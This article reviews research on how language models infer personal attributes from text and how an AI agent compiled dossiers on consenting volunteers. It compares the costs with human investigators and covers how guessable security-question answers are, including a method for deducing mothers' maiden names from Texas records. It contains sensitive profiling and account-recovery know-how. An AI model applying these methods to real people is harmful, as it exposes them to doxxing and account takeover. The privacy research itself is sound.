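GraphProfiler got 80.8% of the ages and 88.5% of the sexes right, or 84.6% overall. The single prompt scored higher, at 92.1% overall, even though it failed on seven users whose histories were too long for the model to read at once. AutoProfiler finished only 144 of the 208 users and scored 57.0% overall. Most of its failures were on long histories, although Du and colleagues had reported that it could handle users with more than 1,500 comments.

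For the 143 users on whom all three methods gave an answer, the single prompt was right 94.8% of the time, GraphProfiler 85.3% and AutoProfiler 82.2%. The single prompt, the simplest method, was the most accurate when the text fitted into the model. GraphProfiler's advantages were that it gave an answer for every user and linked to the source posts.

These are probably the best results on real people for age and sex, but they apply only to users who choose to display both. Those users may write about themselves more openly than others do.

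### Broad and narrow answers

Accuracy can depend more on how specific an answer must be than on which model gives it. In *Assessing Capabilities of Large Language Models in Social Media Analytics*, Davoudi, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) asked four models to infer the occupations and interests of 383 Twitter users from 50 tweets each. The models, including GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, date from 2024.

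The researchers sorted occupations into 18 broad groups and then 38 narrower ones, following the official US classification. They labelled each user after reading the user's profile description and past tweets.

| Model | Occupation, 18 groups | Occupation, 38 groups | Interests, 25 categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 78.3% | 61.9% | 76.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 71.3% | 57.2% | 69.2% |
| GPT-4o | 67.6% | 56.1% | 71.5% |
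| Llama 3.2 | 35.8% | 2.6% | 30.5% |

Gemini's accuracy fell by 16 points when the groups became narrower, and even the narrower groups are much broader than a job title or an employer's name. The newer models were not always better than older methods. Given a few examples, BART, a 2019 language model, reached 70.1% on the broad groups, ahead of GPT-4o.

AutoProfiler with GPT-5 scored 97.5% for occupation on SynthPAI. The Twitter result is lower partly because the task was different, but also because the Twitter users were real people and the test was not limited to facts that a reader had found in their tweets. These users were not typical, since all of them had verified accounts, more than 500 followers and a written profile description.

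### The best-supported figure for each attribute

The table gives priority to results for real people over invented ones, and then to labels based on more than a reader's interpretation of the posts. By this standard, the 2023 experiment still provides the best figures for five of the seven attributes. The last column shows a newer model's results on SynthPAI, which uses invented people whose attributes are known. The percentages for different attributes are not comparable, because picking one of four relationship statuses is easier than naming a place. They also don't measure accuracy for people whose posts contain no cue.

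| Attribute | Accuracy on real people | Source and test | Main limitation | AutoProfiler with GPT-5 on SynthPAI (Du and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 86.2% | Staab and colleagues: GPT-4, 232 Reddit labels | Some answers need only the right country | 89.7% |
| Birthplace | 92.7% | Staab and colleagues: GPT-4, 41 Reddit labels | Writers stated 19 of the 41 outright | 94.8% |
| Age | 80.8% | Khan and colleagues: GraphProfiler with GPT-4o, 208 Reddit users | A range counts if it contains the true age | 84.8% |
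| Relationship status | 91.5% | Staab and colleagues: GPT-4, 165 Reddit labels | Only four options | 92.5% |
| Education | 67.8% | Staab and colleagues: GPT-4, 115 Reddit labels | Level of education only, not the school | 83.5% |
| Income | 62.5% | Staab and colleagues: GPT-4, 40 Reddit labels | Five broad bands and few labels | 78.9% |
| Occupation | 78.3% (18 groups), 61.9% (38 groups) | Davoudi and colleagues: Gemini 1.5 Pro, 383 Twitter users | Verified users with detailed profiles | 97.5% |

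## What do writing samples reveal when the author says little about themselves?

An exam essay or a one-line forum reply may not mention the writer's job, commute or family, so a model has to rely mainly on how the person writes. In tests on language learners' essays, models have identified the writer's first language very accurately from the wording. They have been less reliable on gender, education and age, and they can't infer a pet's name or a street name from wording.

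### Comparing a score with the base rate

Suppose 70% of a forum's users are men, and a model gets the gender of 80% of the users right. Someone who answers "male" every time, without reading a word, is right 70% of the time. This is the base rate, the share of people with the most common answer. Out of 1,000 users, the model gets 200 wrong and the constant guesser gets 300 wrong, so reading the posts removed only a third of the errors:

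(0.80 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 0.33

The model may also be bad at recognising women. If it correctly identifies 650 of the 700 men, it can reach 80% accuracy by identifying only 150 of the 300 women, which is no better than a coin flip. On a forum with equal numbers of men and women, 80% accuracy would mean 60% fewer errors than guessing. For a question with 11 equally common answers, it would mean 78% fewer.

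In an informal 2024 experiment, researchers gave GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, about 300 words per person from essays written in 2012 for profiles on the dating site OkCupid. They compared the model's answers with the details in each user's profile, whereas the labels in the Reddit experiment depended on a reader's judgement. The baseline in the table uses only how common each answer was, and the last column is calculated from the other two.

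| Attribute | Baseline accuracy | GPT-3.5 accuracy | Baseline errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 50.4% | 86% | 72% |
| Ethnicity | 60.2% | 82% | 55% |
| College education | 55.6% | 79% | 53% |
| Age (up to 30, or older) | 53.2% | 66% | 27% |
| Sexual orientation | 93% | 67% | None (errors rose from 7% to 33%) |

GPT-3.5 scored almost the same on age and sexual orientation, but it beat the baseline on age and fell far below it on orientation. The gender baseline may be too low, because about 60% of the people in the full dataset were men. But GPT-3.5 would still have made about 65% fewer errors than a baseline with 60% accuracy.

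The essays apparently contained some information about orientation despite the model's low score on it, but the model was too confident in its guesses. When the researchers rescaled its probabilities to match how often it was right, its Brier score, which penalises confident mistakes, fell from 0.42 to 0.18 (lower is better). The baseline scored 0.29.

People write dating profiles to describe themselves, so the profiles test more than writing style. When the researchers removed profiles with words that gave away the writer's gender, accuracy on gender fell only from 90% to 88%, but the remaining profiles still mentioned hobbies and jobs. Accuracy fell to 80% when they switched to school essays on set topics.

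Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*, tested GPT-4o on the same collection of American school essays and allowed it to answer "uncertain". The model named a gender for only 4% to 13% of the essays, depending on the topic, and was right on 86% to 96% of those.

GPT-4o answered much more often when the question was whether a student was a native English speaker. It gave an answer for nearly every essay and was right 75% to 87% of the time. Yang and colleagues conclude that it can infer first-language background to some extent. But on five of the six topics, 93% to 97% of the students were native speakers, so answering "native" every time would have been more accurate than the model on all five. Its accuracy therefore doesn't show whether it could tell the two groups apart better than chance.

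### First language

People carry habits from their first language into the languages they learn later. A Spanish speaker may write "related with reality" because Spanish uses *con* ("with") there, and a Chinese speaker may leave out "the" because Chinese has no articles. Working out a writer's first language from such habits is called native-language identification.

GPT-4 set a record for identifying a writer's native language from their English. Zhang and Salle (2023), in *Native Language Identification with Large Language Models*, gave it 1,100 essays from the TOEFL English exam, 100 by native speakers of each of 11 languages. It identified the right language 91.7% of the time, compared with 9.1% for random guessing. The previous best system had scored 89% with a separately trained model for each language, while GPT-4 had no training on the task. GPT-4 still got 86.7% right without a list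 of languages to choose from. It most often confused Hindi and Telugu, perhaps because speakers of both learn English in India.

A newer method doesn't ask the model for an answer at all. Uluslu, Gales and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring L1 Backgrounds from L2 English with LLM Token Probabilities*, had Meta's Llama 3.1 calculate how probable each essay would be if its writer's first language were Arabic, then Chinese, and so on:

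score(language) = log P(essay | language)

The predicted language is the one with the highest score. This is Bayes' rule, as in the Melbourne example, with equal starting probabilities, which are appropriate because the test sets contained the same number of texts for every language.

The researchers first masked names, places, nationalities and non-English words. The larger version of Llama 3.1 was then tested on identifying the writer's or speaker's native language. It scored 96.0% on TOEFL essays, with nine native languages represented, and 92.0% on essays from Write & Improve, a website for English learners. On transcripts of spoken answers, with six native languages represented, it scored 84.1%. The Write & Improve result is the most convincing because those essays were not public when Meta released the model in 2024, so the model is unlikely to have been trained on them.

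The smaller version of Llama 3.1 was only about half as accurate when the researchers asked it directly for the language as when they used the scoring method. Its direct answers therefore failed to reflect much of the information available to the model.

Masking names doesn't remove every content cue, as the espresso experiment showed. In that experiment, Uluslu and colleagues also tested a system in which several agents listed only linguistic features, such as errors in word order or spelling, and another agent chose a language from the lists. With Llama 3.3 70B, this system scored 73.7 out of 100 on the original essays and 73.1 on essays with the misleading remark, compared with about 25 for chance. The direct method had scored 96.5 and 31. Linguistic features alone therefore support a score of at least about 74 on this test. The direct method's higher score on the original essays may come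 from content, or from linguistic evidence that the agents left out of their lists.

Correcting a writer's errors removes little of the evidence of their first language. In *The Impact of Editorial Intervention on Detecting Native Language Traces*, Uluslu, Gales and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o identify the first languages of 450 Write & Improve writers from nine language groups. It was right on 88.9% of the original essays and on 85.1% after human experts had corrected only the errors. One Hindi speaker repeatedly used the phrase "As we know", which is grammatical English, and GPT-4o still identified the writer's language after an automatic correction.

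Heavier editing reduced accuracy much more. Accuracy fell to 64.9% when GPT-4o mini corrected the essays without a limit on its changes, and to 28.7% when it paraphrased them.

Learners' essays are also an easier test than fluent speakers' writing. In *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*, Utami and Sasano (2026) trained Qwen3-14B, an openly available model, on 1,600 abstracts of computational linguistics papers from eight language groups, including American and British English. The model then identified the correct group for 72.8% of other abstracts published up to 2015 and 63.3% of those from 2023 to 2025, where chance is 12.5%. With only a few examples instead of this training, it was right on 37.8% of the earlier abstracts and 14.5% of the later ones, the latter barely above chance.

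AI writing tools may explain part of the decline, but the larger drop came between papers published up to 2015 and those from 2016 to 2022, mostly before ChatGPT was released. Utami and Sasano inferred each author's first language from their name and workplace, so some labels may be wrong.

### Gender and age

Models often score well on inferring gender because of what a text mentions, not how it is phrased. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested models on anonymised résumés with different sets of cultural markers. Without any markers, the F1 score for gender, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.472. It rose to 0.774 when the résumés listed languages and activities, 0.861 with volunteering added, and 0.980 with hobbies as well. The markers were part of the experiment, so the results show how well models can link such markers to gender, not how often real résumés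 reveal it.

Sometimes the text adds almost nothing to a model's guess. *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics* (2025) found that models guessed gender about as accurately for suspended accounts, where they could see only a picture and a name, as for accounts with visible posts. The models were apparently relying on the names.

Trained classifiers can find a modest gender signal in text that a general model misses. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi et al., 2025) reports an F1 of 0.694 for a classifier trained to predict gender, compared with 0.495 for random guessing and 0.494 for Llama 3.1, which had no examples to learn from. For age group, the classifier scored 0.351, random guessing scored 0.244, and Llama 3.1 scored only 0.121.

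Newer models can also struggle with age. Besides the matching test on three exam answers, Lee asked the models to estimate the 17-year-old's age without any options. An estimate counted as correct if it was within three years or was a range that included 17. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 33% correct. Claude Fable 5 was correct only 26% of the time, though it had nearly always matched this student's exam answer correctly, and three of the six models were never right. The models would probably do better on more typical teenagers, but the result shows that picking the right age from three options can be much easier than estimating it.

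### Single comments

In *Hidden Signals in Language*, Agarwalla and Sayer (2026) tested how much simple classifiers could infer about a user from a single Reddit comment. They converted more than a million comments from the PANDORA dataset into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then trained the classifiers to predict traits the users had declared. Each test stayed within one subreddit, so the classifier could not use the choice of forum as a cue.

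The researchers report "lift", the improvement in macro-F1 (the average of each group's F1 score) over always guessing the most common answer. The average lift was 0.254 for gender, 0.248 for whether someone was from the US and 0.242 for whether they were under 25. Personality traits were harder to infer, with lifts between 0.204 and 0.226.

These lifts sound larger than they are. If a subreddit has equal numbers of men and women, someone who always answers "male" gets an F1 of 0.67 for men and 0 for women, which average to a macro-F1 of about 0.33. Adding the lift of 0.254 gives about 0.59, compared with 0.50 for flipping a coin. The groups were not always equal, so the actual score may be somewhat higher.

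Even this modest result is probably inflated. Agarwalla and Sayer ran the full test only on combinations of trait and subreddit that had looked promising in earlier trials. They also kept comments in which people described themselves, such as one containing "I'm a single male". The best combination, being under 25 in a subreddit about bipolar disorder, had a lift of 0.443, and the worst had 0.02.

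Khan and colleagues inferred the age and sex of PANDORA users much more accurately, but they gave GPT-4o hundreds of comments per person. GPT-4o is also far more capable than these classifiers, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference came from the extra text.

### How much text a model needs

The best measurements of how text length affects accuracy come from native-language identification. When Zhang and Salle gave GPT-4 increasingly long portions of the TOEFL essays, its accuracy rose until about 1,250 characters, or roughly 240 words, then levelled off. With fewer than 100 characters, the models often refused to answer because there was too little evidence. The synthetic comments in SynthPAI average barely more than 100 characters. Many single comments are therefore probably too short for this kind of inference.

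The newer scoring method shows a similar pattern. Uluslu, Gales and colleagues cut their texts to between 50 and 250 words and often found large gains between 50 and 150 words. Adding more words beyond that usually helped less, although the full transcripts of spoken answers gave a further clear improvement.

There is less evidence for other attributes. In the Llama 2 experiment, the probes' average accuracy rose from about 55% to 80% as 19 people continued their chats. The participants could see the probes' readings, which may have changed how they wrote. Longer chats also contain more facts about the user.

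The length of a writing sample matters most when a model relies on style. Many people occasionally leave out "the", so the model needs to see several such habits before it can single out a likely native language. A content cue, such as a mention of a hook turn, can be enough in a single sentence.

### What style cannot carry

Writing style can reveal an attribute only if people who share that attribute tend to write alike. People with the same first language do, because they carry its grammar and idioms into other languages. Age groups differ in slang and formality, and schooling affects vocabulary and spelling, so style can suggest a broad age band or a level of education. Gender differences are weaker and depend more on the setting.

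Writing style may suggest that someone went to university, but not which primary school they attended. People who grew up on Station Road or whose dogs are called Bella have no common way of writing, so a model can learn such facts only if someone mentions them or a record contains them.

Writing style can still help someone guess a name indirectly, just as knowing a person's ethnicity does. If a model recognises a writer as a native Korean speaker, "Kim" is a much better guess for a relative's surname than it would be for a random stranger, though still wrong for most Koreans.

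## How much cheaper is a model than a human investigator?

An old post, a public record or a relative's photo may reveal the street someone grew up on, which writing style can't. Private investigators charge for finding such things. In the most direct comparison so far, an AI agent that searched for information on its own matched professional investigators at about one eighteenth of the cost. A better-known estimate from 2023 put the model's cost at one hundredth of a human's, but that model only had to read comments the researchers had already collected.

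### Where the factor of 100 comes from

Staab and colleagues compared GPT-4 with the two people who had labelled their 520 Reddit profiles. Each of the two had worked about eight hours a day for a week, which makes 112 hours in total. At an assumed wage of $20 an hour, their work would have cost roughly $2,250. GPT-4 went through the same profiles in 27.5 minutes, for about $20:

time ratio = (112 × 60) / 27.5 ≈ 244

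cost ratio = 2,250 / 20 ≈ 112

The paper rounds these ratios to 240 for time and 100 for cost. A human takes about 13 minutes to work through a single profile, at a cost of about $4.30, compared with 4 cents for GPT-4.

The time ratio depends on how many requests run at once. The researchers compared GPT-4 processing eight profiles at a time with one person labelling the whole dataset alone. They considered this fair because someone who collects profiles in bulk would also process them in bulk. GPT-4 needed 5 to 20 seconds per profile, so it would have taken between about 45 minutes and three hours to process them one by one, which is still 40 to 155 times faster than a person. With more than eight requests at a time, the ratio could have gone far above the 240 reached with eight, but OpenAI limited how many requests a customer could send.

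The cost ratio changes with the price of the model. Newer versions of GPT-4 soon cost a third as much as earlier ones, which would have raised the ratio to about 300 even if they were no better at the task.

Some profiles took the labellers more than half an hour, and they noticed that they slowed down in long sessions. Their job also differed from an investigator's. They had to rate each label for certainty and hardness, which an investigator could have skipped. But an investigator would have had to find the posts and perhaps establish who had written them.

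The comparison also can't show who was more accurate, since the labellers' own answers counted as correct.

AutoProfiler's developers claim that it is 50 times cheaper and 120 times faster than human profilers. ADM+S, an Australian research centre, reports that using language models to infer personal traits from the ads people saw on Facebook was more than 200 times cheaper and 50 times faster than human analysis. That study used 435,000 ads shown to 891 users. The cost and speed ratios need not rise or fall together, because the human's wage affects only the cost and the number of simultaneous requests to the model mainly affects the time.

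### Three investigators and an agent

Paleka, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling*, made a more realistic comparison by hiring three private investigators. The team, from ETH Zurich, Cedar Research and METR, built an agent that investigates people online, then gave it and the investigators the same 88 questions about seven consenting volunteers. The questions covered family, romantic relationships, where the volunteers lived and other personal details.

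Antipov (2026) reports in *Интернет помнит всё, а ИИ знает, где искать. Эпоха цифровой анонимности заканчивается*, an article on a Russian security news site, that the investigators charged an average of $72 an hour. They could use their usual tools, including paid databases and AI services. After about four hours on a case, they had answered 55% of the questions correctly on average, at a cost of $284 per case. The agent reached the same score for $16, about one-eighteenth of the cost. When its average budget rose to $70, it answered 78% correctly. It also answered 15 questions that none of the investigators had answered.

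Four hours at $72 is $288, so the $284 appears to be almost entirely pay. If the investigators also paid for database searches, their work cost somewhat more.

The agent's later answers cost much more than its first ones because some facts take longer to find, for both the agent and people. The 88 questions covered seven people, or 12 to 13 questions each. For each person, the agent got about seven answers right for $16, or $2.30 per correct answer, compared with about $41 for the investigators. Raising the agent's share of correct answers from 55% to 78% added about three per person for another $54, or roughly $19 each.

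The factor of 18 applies only at a score of 55%. The investigators averaged no higher than that, so the $70 the agent needed to reach 78% can't be compared with a human cost. They might have reached 78% with a few more hours, or they might have stopped making progress before then.

Differences in pay don't explain why the factor is 18 for the agent but about 100 for the 2023 experiment. At $72 an hour, the labelling in that experiment would have cost about $8,000, which would raise its factor to about 400. The gap is probably due to the difference in tasks. GPT-4 read each profile once, for 4 cents. The agent, which cost dollars per person, had to search for material, decide whether it concerned the right person, and test its guesses against other sources.

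### What the agent started with

The Reddit experiments started with text by an unnamed writer. The agent instead started with a person's name and some information to distinguish them from others with the same name, then searched for material about them.

An attacker who knows only a pseudonym would first have to link it to a name. A language model can do this for a few dollars, according to The Decoder's *AI can link fake online names to real identities in minutes*. Many attackers wouldn't need this step, since people often use their own names in their email addresses.

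The agent also used much more than posts. Antipov lists social networks, public registers, websites, photographs and commercial databases, including services that search data from past leaks. The researchers gave it no access to confidential government or company systems, and Paleka and colleagues say anyone can query its sources online. But some of these sources cost money, and the leaked data is available only because someone failed to protect it.

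The agent therefore combined three of the four ways to get a security answer: looking it up, buying it and inferring it. Its 78% score covers all three, so it can't be compared with the accuracy figures for inference from posts.

The agent did infer some things. For example, it worked out time zones that people had unintentionally revealed through the times recorded in Git, a system programmers use to save successive versions of their code.

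In other cases it is hard to tell inference from lookup. *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, describes a volunteer whose home address the agent had found. The volunteer was sure that the address was nowhere online and concluded that the agent must have inferred it. The agent may instead have found it in a database the volunteer had never heard of, since people rarely know what a data broker or a leaked customer list contains about them.

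The difference matters for prevention, because deleting old posts would not remove an address from a leaked database.

### Dossiers on about 140 people

The researchers also had the agent write a dossier, a profile compiled from many sources, on each of about 140 volunteers. An ethics review had approved the study. The average dossier had 12,800 words and 12 photographs and cost about $100. Antipov reports that the agent wrote the dossiers with almost no human help.

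Eighty-nine of the volunteers read their whole dossier and completed a questionnaire. On average, they rated the dossiers' accuracy 8.2 out of 10. Their ratings are better evidence than the labels in the Reddit experiment, because people generally know where they were born and whom they have married. But a volunteer may be wrong about a distant relative, or may prefer not to confirm an embarrassing fact. Roughly 50 volunteers did not complete the assessment, and their dossiers may have been better or worse than the rest.

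About 80% of the assessors identified at least one fact that surprised them or that they thought was very hard to find, and the median number of surprising findings was 11. In one case, the agent reconstructed the dates of two relationships and showed that they had overlapped. The volunteer confirmed this and had thought the affair was well hidden. Another dossier revealed that the volunteer's father had disappeared years earlier, which most of the volunteer's friends didn't know. Twenty-seven percent of the assessors thought the information could do serious harm.

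Some of these facts came from other people. Antipov mentions information that relatives and acquaintances had left online, as well as old publications and technical metadata, such as the details a camera stores with a photograph. Someone who posts nothing may still have a cousin who uploads photos of family parties and names everyone in them. Security questions often ask about family, so posts by relatives and acquaintances may matter more for them than the account holder's own.

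The assessors also estimated how long a person would need to produce a comparable dossier. Their median estimate was 30 hours, and 12% doubted that a human specialist could do it at all. 爱范儿 calculates that 30 hours would cost about $2,200 at the investigators' rate, which would make the agent 22 times cheaper.

This is close to the factor of 18 but doesn't confirm it. The assessors weren't investigators, and they had just read a text about themselves as long as a couple of book chapters. They may have overestimated the work because much of the material surprised them. An experienced investigator who knows which database to try first might need far less time. Or the assessors may have underestimated the work, since they saw only what the agent found and not its unsuccessful searches.

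| Task | Human cost per person | Model cost per person | Ratio | Basis for the human cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess up to eight attributes from collected comments (Staab and colleagues) | $4.30 | $0.04 | About 100 | Hours worked by two researchers, at an assumed $20 an hour |
| Answer 55% of the questions about a named person (Paleka and colleagues) | $284 | $16 | 18 | Cost of hired investigators |
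| Write a dossier on a named person (Paleka and colleagues) | About $2,200 | About $100 | 22 | Volunteers' estimate of the hours, at $72 an hour |

Only the middle row uses a human cost from professionals doing the same task as the model.

### What the dossiers got wrong

Almost 97% of the assessors found at least one error in their dossier, but a text of 12,800 words makes many claims, and a single wrong one was enough to put an assessor in that group. The researchers therefore checked the material on 20 volunteers in detail. About 3% of the claims were false, and the researchers couldn't establish whether another 2% or so were true.

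The two results fit together. If each claim has a 3% chance of being false, independently of the others, the chance that a dossier with n claims contains at least one error is

P(at least one error) = 1 − 0.97^n

With 115 claims, this is already 97%. Real errors aren't independent, because an agent that confuses two people will get many facts wrong. But the calculation still shows why nearly everyone can find a mistake in a dossier that is about 95% correct.

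Some of the mistakes were harmless, such as when the agent mistook a family's cat, which had its own Facebook account, for the volunteer's sister. Others were more serious. In one dossier, the agent wrongly accused a volunteer of exaggerating their achievements, an accusation the volunteer said could end a career. According to 爱范儿, the assessors judged 13% of the false statements they rated to be potentially very harmful.

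At the rates above, a dossier of 400 claims would contain 12 false ones, and one or two of those could do serious damage. A reader who doesn't know the person can't tell which claims are false. The accuracy of the rest makes the errors harder to catch, since someone who checks five claims and finds them all correct will tend to believe the sixth.

An error in a dossier could also lead to a wrong security answer. In the case of the cat, an attacker who needed a sibling's name would have confidently given the cat's name.

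The 3% error rate is an average over all kinds of claims, from easy ones, such as a job title on an employer's website, to guesses about an unannounced relationship. If most of the claims were easy, the error rate for the guesses could be many times higher without raising the average much. Cross-checking does seem to help the agent, which also rejected most of the false details that the researchers planted online about one volunteer.

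The agent was right about 95% of the time in the dossiers but only 78% of the time on the 88 questions. One likely reason is that it could leave out of a dossier whatever it couldn't find, but it couldn't choose the questions. The 95% is close to a measure of precision, as the term is used for account linking, while a failure to find something also lowers the 78%. A service asks its security questions whether or not the answers are easy to find, so the 78% is the better guide to how an agent would do on them. It is still a rough guide, because the researchers asked about people's lives in general and did not compare the answers with those on record at any service.

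### How far the comparison carries

Seven people is a very small sample. Each accounts for about a seventh of the questions, so one volunteer with a very common name or no online presence could lower a score by as much as 14 percentage points. The comparison between the agent and the investigators is more reliable than either score alone, because both investigated the same seven people, and an easy group would have raised both scores.

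The volunteers may also differ from the general public. People with a lot to hide are probably less likely to volunteer for an investigation of their private lives. People who take part in a study by AI researchers may have spent more time online than most, and so left more to find.

The investigators couldn't interview anyone, visit places or consult records that exist only on paper. An investigator who could phone a former neighbour might learn the name of a childhood dog in ten minutes, even if no website mentions it. The result therefore applies only to online research, which is one part of an investigator's work, but the most important part for an attacker who wants to target many strangers from a desk.

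Nobody has independently repeated the experiment. The paper is a preprint dated 1 December 2026 that has not yet been peer reviewed, and the researchers have kept the agent's implementation private to prevent misuse. Anyone else would have to build their own agent first, and the $16 appears to cover only running it. Building it is a one-off expense, so its cost per person falls as the agent investigates more people.

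Even if a model were really 5 times cheaper than an investigator rather than 18, the lower cost would weaken a protection most people have never had to think about. Paleka and colleagues write that "the average person was never worth the effort of an investigation." Lawyers call this protection practical obscurity, meaning that information is public but scattered over so many places that hardly anyone will put it together. Targeted attacks on security questions didn't scale in 2010 for the same reason.

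The saving is this large only if nobody checks the agent's work. One hour of an investigator's time would raise the cost of a $16 investigation to $88 and reduce the saving from a factor of 18 to about 3. A journalist or an employer who needs to know whether a claim is true has to pay for that hour, but an attacker answering a security question doesn't, because the service checks each answer for free until the permitted guesses run out.

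## How easily could security answers be guessed before language models?

Language models add to the risk only where they do better than older methods, such as guessing or searching public records. An attacker has no reason to pay $16 for an investigation if a free guess would work. In studies from 2005 to 2015, guesses were right surprisingly often for some questions, and public records revealed many people's answers.

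### Popular answers

For years, Google used security questions as a last resort for account recovery, when a user could not receive a code by text message or email. Bonneau and colleagues studied hundreds of millions of answers that Google users had registered. Counting how often each answer occurs gives the k-guess success rate directly, so they didn't need to simulate an attacker.

A single guess of "pizza" would have correctly answered "What is your favorite food?" for 19.7% of English-speaking users, according to *New Research*, a 2015 blog post by Bursztein and Caron, who co-wrote the study. The post's other examples come from different languages and allow ten guesses.

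| Question | Users' language | Guesses | Chance of a correct guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite food | English | 1 | 19.7% |
| Favourite food | Korean | 10 | 43% |
| City of birth | Korean | 10 | 39% |
| First teacher's name | Arabic | 10 | Nearly 24% |
| Father's middle name | Spanish | 10 | 21% |

Some answers are common for cultural reasons, such as when many people share a few family names. Korean speakers' birthplaces are probably easy to guess because so many Korean speakers come from a few large cities. A service that allows only three guesses would be safer than the ten-guess figures suggest.

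An attacker can find out cheaply which answers are common. Bonneau and colleagues paid a crowdsourcing service $100 to ask 1,000 people for their favourite food and their father's middle name. The survey took less than a day, and the resulting ranking of answers was good enough to guess Google users' answers effectively. An attacker pays the $100 once, however many accounts they try, whereas the agent's $16 buys answers about only one person.

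A correct guess was not enough to get into a Google account, since Google combined the answer with other signals before restoring access. The percentages therefore measure how easily the answers could be guessed, not how many accounts an attacker could have taken over.

For *Personal knowledge questions for fallback authentication* (2008), Rabkin had volunteers go through the forgotten-password procedure for their own accounts at 20 financial websites. Fifteen of the sites used security questions, about either personal facts or account details. He collected more than 200 questions about personal facts and used his own judgement to sort them by weakness.

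Rabkin called a question guessable if a single answer would be right for more than 1% of Americans. "How old were you when you were married?" qualifies easily, because 30% of Americans marry between 25 and 30. At most of the institutions, at least a third of the questions were guessable. If the site picks one of its questions at random, the first guess should succeed at least this often:

(1/3) × 1% ≈ 0.3%

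Rabkin expected the rate to exceed 1% with the second and third tries that banks usually allowed. Two years later, other researchers used public statistics to estimate a similar rate, 1 in 80. The 1% figure is cautious because a guessable question can be far weaker than that threshold, as the pizza example shows.

Guessing security answers could be profitable even with a 1% success rate if trying another account costs almost nothing. But Rabkin knew of no publicised large-scale attack on personal online banking that used this method. He suggested that tricking customers into giving up their passwords was easier or more profitable, and that thieves had trouble getting money out of the accounts they broke into.

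*Analyzing 4 Million Real-World Personal Knowledge Questions* (2015) studied 3.9 million answers leaked from an online dating site, which had stored them as plain text. The answers came from a different population than Google's and confirmed earlier findings from lists that were not public, including Google's. The leak also put people at risk if they had given the same answers on other sites, because they can't change facts such as the name of their first school.

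### Made-up answers

Bonneau and colleagues found that one guess at a frequent flyer number would match the answers of 4.2% of English-speaking users, even though real numbers are unique and should be almost impossible to guess. Many people had made up a number instead of entering a real one, and they had made up the same ones.

Phone numbers had the same problem. An American number has seven digits, or ten with the area code, and hyphens or brackets add a few characters. Many answers had lengths that don't fit any usual way of writing a phone number, so they probably weren't phone numbers.

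Bonneau and colleagues surveyed people about why they gave false answers to security questions. Some thought a false answer would be easier to remember, and others wanted to make it harder to guess. The blog post reports that 37% of people give false answers to make them harder to guess, but the study's abstract gives that figure only for users who admitted to giving fake answers. The share of all users who do this must therefore be lower than 37%.

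Rabkin asked 46 people how honestly they answered security questions. Thirty-eight percent said they always told the truth, 18% seldom lied, 31% sometimes lied and 13% usually did. His sample was small and included many people with computer training, so it represents the general public poorly. Still, the results suggest that the true answer to a security question is the accepted one more often than not.

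False answers to security questions hinder an attacker who has worked out the truth, but they help one who tries popular answers. At Google, they helped enough to make some questions much less secure than they seemed. A person can still benefit from lying if the lie is unusual.

### Maiden names from Texas records

An attacker who knows the account holder's name can look for the true answer. In *Messin’ with Texas* (2005), Griffith and Jakobsson investigated how many Texans' mothers' maiden names they could deduce from public birth and marriage records.

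Some people's mothers' maiden names could be read directly from public records. Texas withheld the parents' names on a birth record for only 50 years, although most people live well beyond 50. The released records gave the mothers' maiden names of 1,114,680 men born between 1923 and 1949. Women were harder to trace because many had changed their surname, but marriage records made it possible to match 288,751 of them.

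For younger people, the researchers looked for the parents' marriage. They measured the uncertainty about a mother's maiden name in bits of entropy, where 0 bits means that only one name remained possible. Without any records, the uncertainty was 12.92 bits. Knowing that the person's surname was Smith reduced it only to 12.18 bits, because so many Smiths had married in Texas. With a very rare surname, it could fall to zero.

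An attacker can guess a mother's maiden name from marriage records without knowing which marriage is the right one, because several of the possible brides may share a surname. Griffith and Jakobsson give the example of 40 possible marriages in which 30 of the brides were called Martinez and 5 were called Lopez. The chance of picking the right couple is 1 in 40, but "Martinez" has a 75% chance of being the right answer, and guessing "Lopez" next raises the total chance to 87.5%.

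| What the researchers used | People left with one possible name | Share of the relevant birth records |
|---|---|---|
| Surname only | 82,272 | 1.04% |
| Surname, birth year and county of birth | 2,355,828 | 29.8% |
| Full name with a suffix such as "Jr." | 344,463 | 60.5% |

The "one possible name" could still be wrong. The second row is based on the assumption that the parents married in the county where the child was born, no more than about five years before the birth. If they had married in another state, or never married, the only couple left on the list would be someone else's parents. Griffith and Jakobsson acknowledge that a wider range of years gives fewer but more reliable matches. They do not report checking their results against known maiden names, so the error rate is unknown.

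The same method supposedly left 47.5% of people with at most 1 bit of uncertainty, the equivalent of choosing between two equally likely names. But the published count is the same for cutoffs of 1, 2 and 3 bits, which would mean that nobody had three to eight equally likely candidates. That is hard to believe with millions of records, so the 47.5% figure may be wrong.

Griffith and Jakobsson claim to have deduced the mothers' maiden names of 4,105,111 Texans. The groups described above, apart from the surname-only matches, add up to almost exactly this number, so anyone who belonged to two groups, such as a "Jr." whose birth year and county also led to a single name, may have been counted twice.

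Even if the true number were half as large, two computer scientists would have found the answer to the best-known security question for about two million strangers, at almost no cost per person. Language models can hardly improve on that for people with complete online records, but they could help guess the answers of people who don't appear in such records.

Texas removed its birth indexes from the web in 2000 out of concern that adopted children would use them to identify their biological parents, but other websites had already copied parts of them. The state's death indexes were still on its server more than two years after it had supposedly taken them down.

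### What a search could find in 2008

About 12% of the questions in Rabkin's collection asked for something that profiles on Facebook and similar social networks displayed in a fixed field, such as a date of birth or the year someone left college, so a simple program could collect the answers. Rabkin did not test this on real profiles, some of which would have been empty or private.

Many more answers were scattered across old personal pages, club membership lists and short newspaper profiles. A patient person could find and understand them, but Rabkin wrote that they were "beyond the reach of today's commodity information retrieval techniques." He expected them to become easier to find as search improved and people shared more. He distinguished answers a program could collect from those that needed a human reader, but software that can read ordinary prose removes much of that distinction.

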